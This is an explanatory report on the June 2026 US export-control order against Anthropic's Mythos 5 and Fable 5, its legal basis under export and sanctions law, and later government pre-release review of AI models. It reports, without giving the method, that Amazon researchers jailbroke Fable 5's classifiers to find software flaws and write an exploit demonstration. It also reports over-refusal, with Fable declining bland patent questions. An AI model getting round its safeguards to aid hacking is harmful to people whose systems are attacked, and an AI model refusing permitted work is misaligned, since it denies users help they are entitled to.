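Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders, could use it. Fable 5 was for the public. If someone asked Fable 5 for help with hacking, automated filters called classifiers were meant to catch the request and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8.

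The filters mattered a great deal because anyone who got completely past them would in effect have Mythos 5, as Uren points out in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had conceded at the launch that it could probably never rule this out. It set the filters to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would reach only routine security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

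People close to Anthropic say the government had agreed to the release, while Uren cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios'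 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### The June 12 letter

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. An administration official said colleagues had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes another official as telling Politico that the administration turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

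An official said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said the company's executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

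The 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21. The two sides had some time to talk in between, but neither has published a record of what it offered.

In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick required a licence to export, reexport or transfer the models to "any destination worldwide", or to provide them to a foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not permanent residents.

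Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. The company could apply for licences through BIS's usual online portal, and the licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. But these were individual licences, meant for particular transactions. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, so it could hardly have applied for a licence for each foreign user.

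### Why Americans lost access too

By about 10 p.m. that evening, both models were offline for everyone. Anthropic's other models kept running.

Anthropic said the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have excluded most users abroad, but not foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. If a business customer such as a Chicago bank employed a hundred Indian engineers, Anthropic would have had to get the bank to identify them and lock them out on a Friday night. Mythos 5 posed the same problem on a smaller scale, because Anthropic knew which organisations had access but probably not the citizenship of everyone who worked there. Given several weeks, Anthropic might have found a way to keep serving Americans. But it had no time to prepare and faced the threat of criminal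 penalties, so switching the models off was the safe choice.

The order also caused problems inside Anthropic. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born employees need its models for their work. Some of them may have been among the people best placed to repair the model's safeguards, but the order required them to have a licence to use it.

American customers had done nothing wrong and received no warning. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane notes that contracts for online services often give customers a credit for a short outage and a right to leave after a very long one. The order was withdrawn after 18 days, which falls between the two. The firm advises customers to negotiate terms for shutdowns ordered by the government, such as help in moving to another model.

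Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. Later in the year, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its customer relationships, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Two weeks of talks

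President Trump brought Lutnick further into the talks over the weekend because Lutnick oversees export policy, according to *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them.

By Tuesday those talks had ended with the order still in force. According to press reports, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards, so Anthropic could not have met that demand.

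Meanwhile, the number of security experts signing the June 14 open letter rose from more than 80 to more than 100. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to SecurityWeek. They asked for an open and scientific process for judging such risks in future.

One of them, Katie Moussouris of the firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's paper, which was not public, according to *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the paper. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic had shared the paper with her.

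On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when the models could return.

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials as the talks continued. Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction, according to people cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Lutnick addressed his next two letters to Brown.

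### How the models came back

| Date of letter | What Lutnick decided | What he could still do |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic needs a licence before any foreign person can use either model | Keep the requirement until BIS sends another letter |
| June 26 | No licence for Mythos 5 for listed organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | Change the list "at any time" |
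| June 30 | No licence for either model | Reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

The second letter came two weeks after the first, not the one week given in Mayer Brown's note. It covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month, so many of those firms still lacked access.

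Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 before Fable, which has more safeguards. This may be because he could check a list of 100 organisations, while anyone could sign up for Fable. It is harder to understand why the letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, exempted Anthropic's staff only for Mythos 5. On paper, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable, the safer version of the same model.

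Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, and cloud customers regained access soon afterwards. Anthropic said it would keep coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos 5. It no longer needed a licence to give them access, but evidently did not want to do so without the government's agreement.

### What Anthropic agreed to

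Lutnick named three commitments in the June 30 letter, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The exact terms are not public, but Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time.
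- When a new model makes a real advance in areas relevant to national security, the government will get early access to test both the model and its safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

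It is unclear how much of this was a concession. Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and said the commitments partly reflected that work. It also wanted an industry standard for its own reasons. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a way to score jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion.

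The new classifier was the clearest concession, and Anthropic admitted that it would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A columnist for Steptoe, who had already seen Fable refuse to answer bland patent questions because the patents covered drugs, found it "even touchier than before". *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some other users complained that its performance had got worse.

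Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not promise Anthropic a hearing or appeal if he did. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### What the letters had to do with China and Russia

In the first letter, Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. He mentioned this risk more briefly in the next two letters, writing that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" of the models.

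As Harvard Law Review observes, Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use the models would serve. He also did not explain why a risk from a few countries required a licence for Canadians. Anthropic said that the first letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear what had changed Lutnick's mind about diversion when he withdrew the order.

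The jailbreak and diversion are plausibly connected. A Chinese intelligence officer could open a Fable account under a false name, and a serious jailbreak would make that account much more useful. The new classifier would limit the harm from such an account but would not stop the officer from opening one. Officials may have reasoned this way, but nobody has published evidence that a foreign intelligence service had used Fable.

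### Danger, misunderstanding or grudge?

The administration says Anthropic was reckless. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If this account is true, it was reasonable to act within a day. The account would also explain why Commerce left other developers' existing models alone, since an official told Axios none of them had reached the level of Mythos.

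The recklessness account does not explain why the government let the release go ahead after helping to test the safeguards, or why the order was aimed at foreigners when an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Officials may have used export law because they had no other quick way to recall an AI model. And a flaw in Fable's safeguards was no reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had few safeguards to bypass and which the public could not use.

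Suspicion about China may explain the action against Mythos 5. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a couple of weeks before the order, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls for giving Mythos to a foreign telecoms company they linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was also pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. But Anthropic says it cut the telecoms company off when asked, and that the White House did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the order.

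Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding about a narrow flaw. It later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities Fable had found for Amazon. It also reported that all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, Commerce's own testing office, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order looks weak.

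The tests and the summary of CAISI's view both come from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. Still, its account is consistent with the security experts' reaction and with how the dispute ended, with a better filter and some promises. It does not explain why at least five companies besides Amazon were worried enough to call officials. "Misunderstanding" also seems too mild a word, because officials had threatened Anthropic with the same kind of controls a few weeks earlier.

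Uren criticises the government for relying on a chief executive's phone calls instead of a formal assessment, but he also thinks Anthropic was foolish to argue. He advises the company to "just say yes!" the next time officials ask it to reassess its guardrails.

Some critics suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

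Officials' comments to Axios suggest some hostility toward Anthropic. One said that "everybody" had called the company a bad actor, and the administration disliked its use of a cybersecurity expert whom it considered a "radical Democrat". Such hostility would help explain why officials were so quick to believe the worst about a flaw that Anthropic could apparently reproduce in rival models.

The Pentagon dispute probably made officials less patient with Anthropic, but they could have issued the order without it. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection between the two. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from hurting it. Officials also lifted the order after 18 days, which they would have had little reason to do if they had wanted to punish the company. The government's concern was not confined to Anthropic,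 since it asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model that same month.

Amazon's paper, or any assessment CAISI made before June 12, would settle much of the argument about the danger. Five senators were still asking the administration in an August 3 letter how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

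## Is letting a foreigner use a model an export under US law?

Letting a foreigner use a model is probably not an export if the foreigner only sends prompts and reads the replies. Such a user never receives the model or sees how it works, and BIS has long treated the use of software on someone else's computer as a service. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights probably is an export. Commerce took a much broader view of what counts as an export in its June 12, 2026 letter to Anthropic. Part of that view is defensible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But Commerce withdrew the letter after 18 days, and there is no report of a court ruling on it.

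### The two powers Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which deals with emerging technologies, and on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a regulation about military intelligence.

Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to lead a regular process, with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The process must include a public comment period. Commerce must then control exports of these technologies, and it can start at once "by informing a person that a license is required for export".

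Congress therefore provided for is-informed letters, but only for technology that the agencies have already identified. There is no public sign that they had identified Fable, Mythos or frontier models in general. Kessler argues that is-informed letters need no interagency review. That may be right for most of them, but a letter under section 4817 depends on an interagency process that should have happened earlier. In questions published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked Lutnick on what basis he could bypass that process.

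Commerce could reply that in 2018 BIS asked for public comments on 14 categories of emerging technology, including AI and machine learning. But BIS was asking how to decide which technologies in those categories mattered, and a general question about AI is a weak basis for controlling two products more than seven years later.

The military-intelligence regulation requires no such process. Mayer Brown explains that BIS can use it to require a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. BIS has often sent letters of this general kind to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* points out, but it had never sent one this broad.

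Under either power, Commerce can require a licence only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. BIS can write to a company to require a licence for an export that used to be free of controls, but the letter cannot make an activity an export if it isn't one already. In the sentence News Times quoted, Lutnick demanded a licence before the "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, without mentioning prompts or remote use. A lawyer might have told Anthropic that ordinary chats fell outside the order, but relying on that advice would have been risky. Officials had given the company only about 90 minutes to comply, and it faced criminal penalties if the advice was wrong.

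Commerce evidently meant to cover remote use. In the June 26 letter quoted by Axios, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for exports and deemed exports of Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, and those organisations used the model over the internet.

### Is a model technology or software?

The EAR cover goods, software and technology. Mayer Brown quotes the statute's definition of technology, which includes information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. A turbine's blueprints are technology because they help someone build the turbine. Lutnick did not say which items Fable and Mythos help people develop, produce or use.

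The weights fit the definition better than the whole service does, because running a copy of the model requires them. BIS classed them as technology in its 2025 rule, and Rozenshtein calls them "the cleanest fit" for export controls. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not chosen with chatbots in mind.

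A running model is also partly software, which BIS can control. But the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code, and section 4817 covers only technology. Commerce therefore has good reason to treat the model as technology, but it then has to show that the user receives some of that technology.

### What does the user receive?

In ECRA, Congress defined an export to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. When someone in Paris sends Fable a prompt, the model stays on its server. Whether a foreign person's use of Fable in Boston is an export depends on whether the reply "releases" technology or source code.

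BIS explained what counts as a release in a 2016 rule. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to its technology. The person has to learn something about the technology. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model.

Three BIS advisory opinions also count against Commerce. In 2009 BIS treated renting out computing power as a service. In 2011 it advised that a cloud company does not make a deemed export just because its foreign staff run servers on which customers keep controlled data. In 2014 it concluded that letting customers use software online that they cannot download is not an export either. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a chatbot.

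BIS bases an advisory opinion on the facts a company describes. The opinion is not a law, and BIS can change its mind. None of the three companies was offering a model that could write working attack code. Congress also used the word "include" in its definition of an export, so Commerce can argue that the list in the definition is not complete.

But companies had relied on the opinions for years, and Mayer Brown noted on June 30 that all three were still on BIS's website. BIS's letter to Anthropic contradicted that published advice without withdrawing it. The November 2026 rule on rented chips also suggests that officials had some doubts about the June theory. If remote use already counted as an export, there would have been little need to control rentals indirectly, through the supply of chips.

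The definition of a deemed export in 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(a)(2) excludes object code, which also counts against Commerce. An American firm can give a foreign visitor a complete copy of a finished program without making a deemed export. It would be odd to treat the firm more strictly for letting the same visitor type questions into a program on a distant server. This argument applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export.

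### From a few countries to every foreigner

Even if using a model were an export, Commerce would still have to justify the reach of the order. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement based on the military-intelligence regulation "without precedent".

The regulation does give Commerce some room to restrict exports to countries other than China, since controls on China alone would not stop diversion through them. If BIS learned that a reseller in Singapore was passing Fable to the Chinese military, it could require a licence for sales to that reseller. Moonshot AI's fraudulent Claude accounts show that diversion is a real risk. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give concerns about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

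But the power applies to "specific" exports, and it is hard to describe every export of a product to every foreigner as specific. Commerce would have to find an unacceptable risk of diversion everywhere, including among foreign staff in Anthropic's offices.

Section 4817 supports a worldwide rule better. Commerce must consider the destination and the likely users, and must at least require licences for embargoed countries, but it may go further. Commerce does not have to require licences for finished products that a company generally offers to its customers, a fair description of Fable, but it may do so. The missing identification process is a much bigger obstacle for Commerce than the section's provisions on countries.

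### Was Fable already published?

Fable was in wide use before the order, and according to the Harvard Law Review, the exception for published technology and software (15 C.F.R. § 734.7) gives Anthropic "a plausible out".

The exception looks weaker on a strict reading. Millions of people could use Fable, but none of them could obtain its weights. The exception also requires a company to make the material available without restricting its further spread, but Anthropic bars some countries and forbids distillation. There is no real case for applying the exception to Mythos 5, because only vetted organisations could use it.

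The exception is awkward for Commerce, though. If access to Fable releases the model, Anthropic had already released it to much of the public before the letter arrived. Commerce could argue that the model was still secret, but that would mean using it had not revealed it.

### The best case for Commerce

Commerce could argue that use resembles transfer when the user distils the model. A laboratory that distils a model doesn't get the weights, but it may get much of the capability that made them worth controlling. BIS's test is whether the recipient learns the technology, and a successful distiller arguably does.

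Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy with object code, that the possibility of distillation should not turn a model's answer into a release of the model. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, though this is difficult and inefficient. BIS still does not treat giving someone object code as releasing source code.

Distillation also requires an enormous number of answers. Perhaps a million of them together amount to a release, but that does not mean a single answer does. Distillation would therefore not justify an order that covers a Canadian accountant who asks Fable to fix a spreadsheet.

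Rozenshtein's suggestion is more promising for the government. An individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use an item the EAR already cover, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. Commerce would then not have to show that the user learned anything about the model, because the user receives the answer itself.

Suppose a customer in Minsk asks a model how to build a tool for installing spyware on other people's phones, and the model explains it in detail. If a human consultant in Virginia emailed the same explanation to Minsk, BIS could easily call that an export. The control list has an entry for technology used to develop "intrusion software", although it exempts information shared to report and fix vulnerabilities.

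This argument would justify controlling certain answers, but Lutnick restricted two whole models. Harvard Law Review points out that he mentioned no individual outputs and no controlled items that those outputs might help build. Answers nobody has asked for yet are also only "potential", which is not enough for a release under BIS's 2016 explanation.

To justify banning all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, Commerce has to argue that the ban is a precaution. Rozenshtein thinks this argument depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. If they reliably stop the dangerous answers, there is little reason to ban all foreign use. If they don't, nobody can tell in advance which conversation will produce a controlled answer. The legal argument therefore depends partly on the disputed jailbreak. Anthropic says the flaws found with it were minor and already publicly known, according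 to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Information that is already public generally falls outside the EAR, so if Anthropic is right, even the worst answers in the dispute might not have been controlled.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been concerned mainly with these offensive abilities and may not have meant to claim power over AI models in general. For that purpose, the firm suggests, it would be more orderly for BIS to identify the technical features that worry it and then publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that are not yet on the control list. Every developer would then at least know which models were controlled.

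### Why not use sanctions law?

The government might have tried sanctions against foreign users of Fable instead. Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, gets most of its power from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That law covers many dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, and the government would not have to show that anything had left the country.

But IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials", known as the Berman Amendment, protects materials such as books, films and news. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington stopped Commerce from using IEEPA to remove TikTok from American app stores, finding that the ban probably interfered with the exchange of such materials. A developer could argue that a chatbot's essays and summaries are informational materials too. The government would reply that OFAC applies the exemption only to materials that already exist, while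 a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. No court seems to have decided this question for AI.

The Berman Amendment's limit applies to section 4817, although Harvard Law Review describes it as one that the EAR lack. The EAR in general do lack it, but Congress barred Commerce from using section 4817 to control technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. The informational-materials argument therefore applies to section 4817, one of Lutnick's two grounds, as well as to sanctions.

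Sanctions would also have been awkward because OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter and would have needed another way to act against a single company at short notice. Harvard Law Review also considers Executive Order 13873, which lets the government act against foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in American information technology. President Trump issued it in 2019 to deal with foreign products coming into the country. Agencies acting under it have to decide which countries or persons are adversaries, so it would be a strange basis for a rule that applies to Canadians.

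Sanctions would suit a ban on Russian users or named Chinese companies much better than a ban on all foreigners. Commerce could also have acted more narrowly under its own rule, 15 C.F.R. § 744.6. That rule requires Americans to have a licence, even if they export nothing, to provide services that they know may help military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 744.6 is not among the sections that HEAL Security lists from Lutnick's letter.

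### An engineer, a Canadian and a Shanghai firm

If an Indian citizen on a work visa at a San Francisco laboratory can open the files that hold a model's weights, that access is probably a release of technology, which would make it a deemed export to India. The laboratory could argue that weights are more like object code, but BIS classed them as technology in 2025, and a court might well agree with BIS.

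Even so, the laboratory would normally need a licence only if BIS sent it a letter, because weights no longer have their own entry on the control list. BIS could defend the letter most easily if it had evidence about this engineer or project. A general worry about Chinese military intelligence is a weaker reason to stop an Indian engineer from doing the job.

A Canadian who works for an energy company in Houston uses the same model to write reports. This is a deemed export only if a reply reveals technology or source code, and a summary of last month's drilling costs does not. Even if a reply revealed controlled technology, the export would be to Canada, which can receive most items on the control list without a licence. Lutnick's letter still covered this employee, and this is the hardest of the three cases for Commerce to defend.

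If the employee moves to Calgary and keeps the same account, the deemed-export rule no longer applies. The legal question is then whether anything has left the United States. The Canadian still receives only text, so the answer is probably the same.

If a firm in Shanghai uses the model remotely to write software, the exclusion of object code does not help it, because the firm is abroad. But the model is not sent to Shanghai, and under BIS's 2014 advice using it from there is not an export. Sending a reply that contained controlled technology could be an export to China and could need a licence. The developer may have no practical way to check millions of replies for controlled technology, which is one reason to refuse the customer altogether, as Anthropic does under its own policy.

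But if the Shanghai firm works for Chinese military intelligence, a developer that knows this needs a licence under § 744.6, whether or not the replies are exports. The government therefore already had a power that covered the customer it said it feared most. That power depends on the developer knowing who the customer is, so it fails if a spy opens an account under a false name.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

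The only reported court challenge to the June order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion said losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, because competitors would gain ground it could never recover.

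Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement, The Next Web reported. Anthropic is not a party to the suit. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Harvard Law Review reports that Legion also argued that using a model through the cloud is not a release and that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

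Legion has to show that Commerce lacked the power to act. ECRA bars the usual kind of lawsuit over an agency's bad decision, so showing that Lutnick overreacted to the jailbreak would not be enough. The cloud opinions and the lack of an identification process would help Legion show that Commerce lacked this power.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, as Spencer Fane notes. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so the government can argue there is nothing left to set aside. Legion can reply that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

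Judges sometimes refuse to dismiss a case when a government department ends the disputed action to avoid a ruling. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a ruling or dismissal, so Commerce's theory remains untested in court.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS the power that Lutnick claimed. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, five months before the letter, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026).

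The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a bill printed in full in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the commerce secretary finds that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill adds remote access to ECRA alongside exports, including in the provision that lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence.

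The bill's supporters evidently thought BIS lacked this power. Michael Lawler, the sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence against the June order, since the House would have had little reason to pass it if remote use were already an export.

The evidence is helpful but not decisive, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Most of the debate was about rented chips, though one supporter mentioned tools for offensive hacking. BIS's advice since 2009 is better evidence of what the existing rules mean.

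If the House bill became law, Commerce would find an order like the June one much easier to defend, though it would still have to show that the model was an item subject to ECRA. The bill covers any "foreign person", so a secretary who found a serious enough risk could require a licence even for Canadians. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described it more narrowly, telling the House that it concerned users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

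The bill is not yet law. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the legislation on July 30 as still moving through Congress. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* considers the Senate version's definition of "cloud infrastructure services" too narrow. A developer that sells answers from its own model could argue that it does not sell infrastructure, so the Senate's wording might let BIS control rented chips without resolving the dispute over Fable.

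## Do American developers now need government approval to release a model?

No law requires American developers to get approval before releasing a model, and President Trump disclaimed any such requirement in an executive order of June 2, 2026. But later that month, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request and waited for officials to agree before launching them widely. The government also helps choose which companies can use some models early. It has not published its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much ties to China or Russia count against an applicant.

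### What Executive Order 14409 offers

Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

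The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Suppose a developer wants a few banks and power companies to start using a covered model on May 1. It can give officials access from April 1, 30 days earlier, and the developer and officials agree on which banks and power companies get the model first. The public release could come days or months after May 1, because the order doesn't limit how long these partners can use the model before the public does. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* describes the 30 days as the period before the public release, but the order's text mentions only release to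 partners.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for review, and industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump also objected to an earlier version, saying the United States was leading China and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews too, but dropped the idea. Rivalry with China was therefore a reason to keep the review short and voluntary.

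Trump wrote that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models, so the clause limits only that section. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, including the export powers that Commerce used against Anthropic ten days later. A third clause gives nobody the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue the government for making the voluntary review compulsory.

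Commerce has only a small part in the review itself. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead it and consult Commerce through its standards institute. The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to see major models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so early access for the government was not new. The bigger change was that officials would now help pick a developer's first customers.

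The Congressional Research Service also points out that a developer can decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find every danger. It warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target, presumably for Chinese and Russian intelligence services among others.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but instead gave the models to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" that day and explained that the government had asked for the change. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the limited return of Mythos 5 a few hours later. Anthropic was under a formal licence requirement, while OpenAI was responding to a request, but their customers ended up in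 much the same position.

OpenAI's public statement, quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean only that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. Altman reportedly made a stronger claim to staff, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relaying a report by The Information).

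Government records support Altman's version. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they include 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated from June 25 to September 17, that identify partners "cleared" for early access. The first is dated the day before OpenAI's launch, but the government has not revealed which model each message concerns.

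On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The wait had lasted 12 days. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI opposed making such government vetting the long-term norm for model releases, but said it had agreed this time because it was the best way to get the models to more people.

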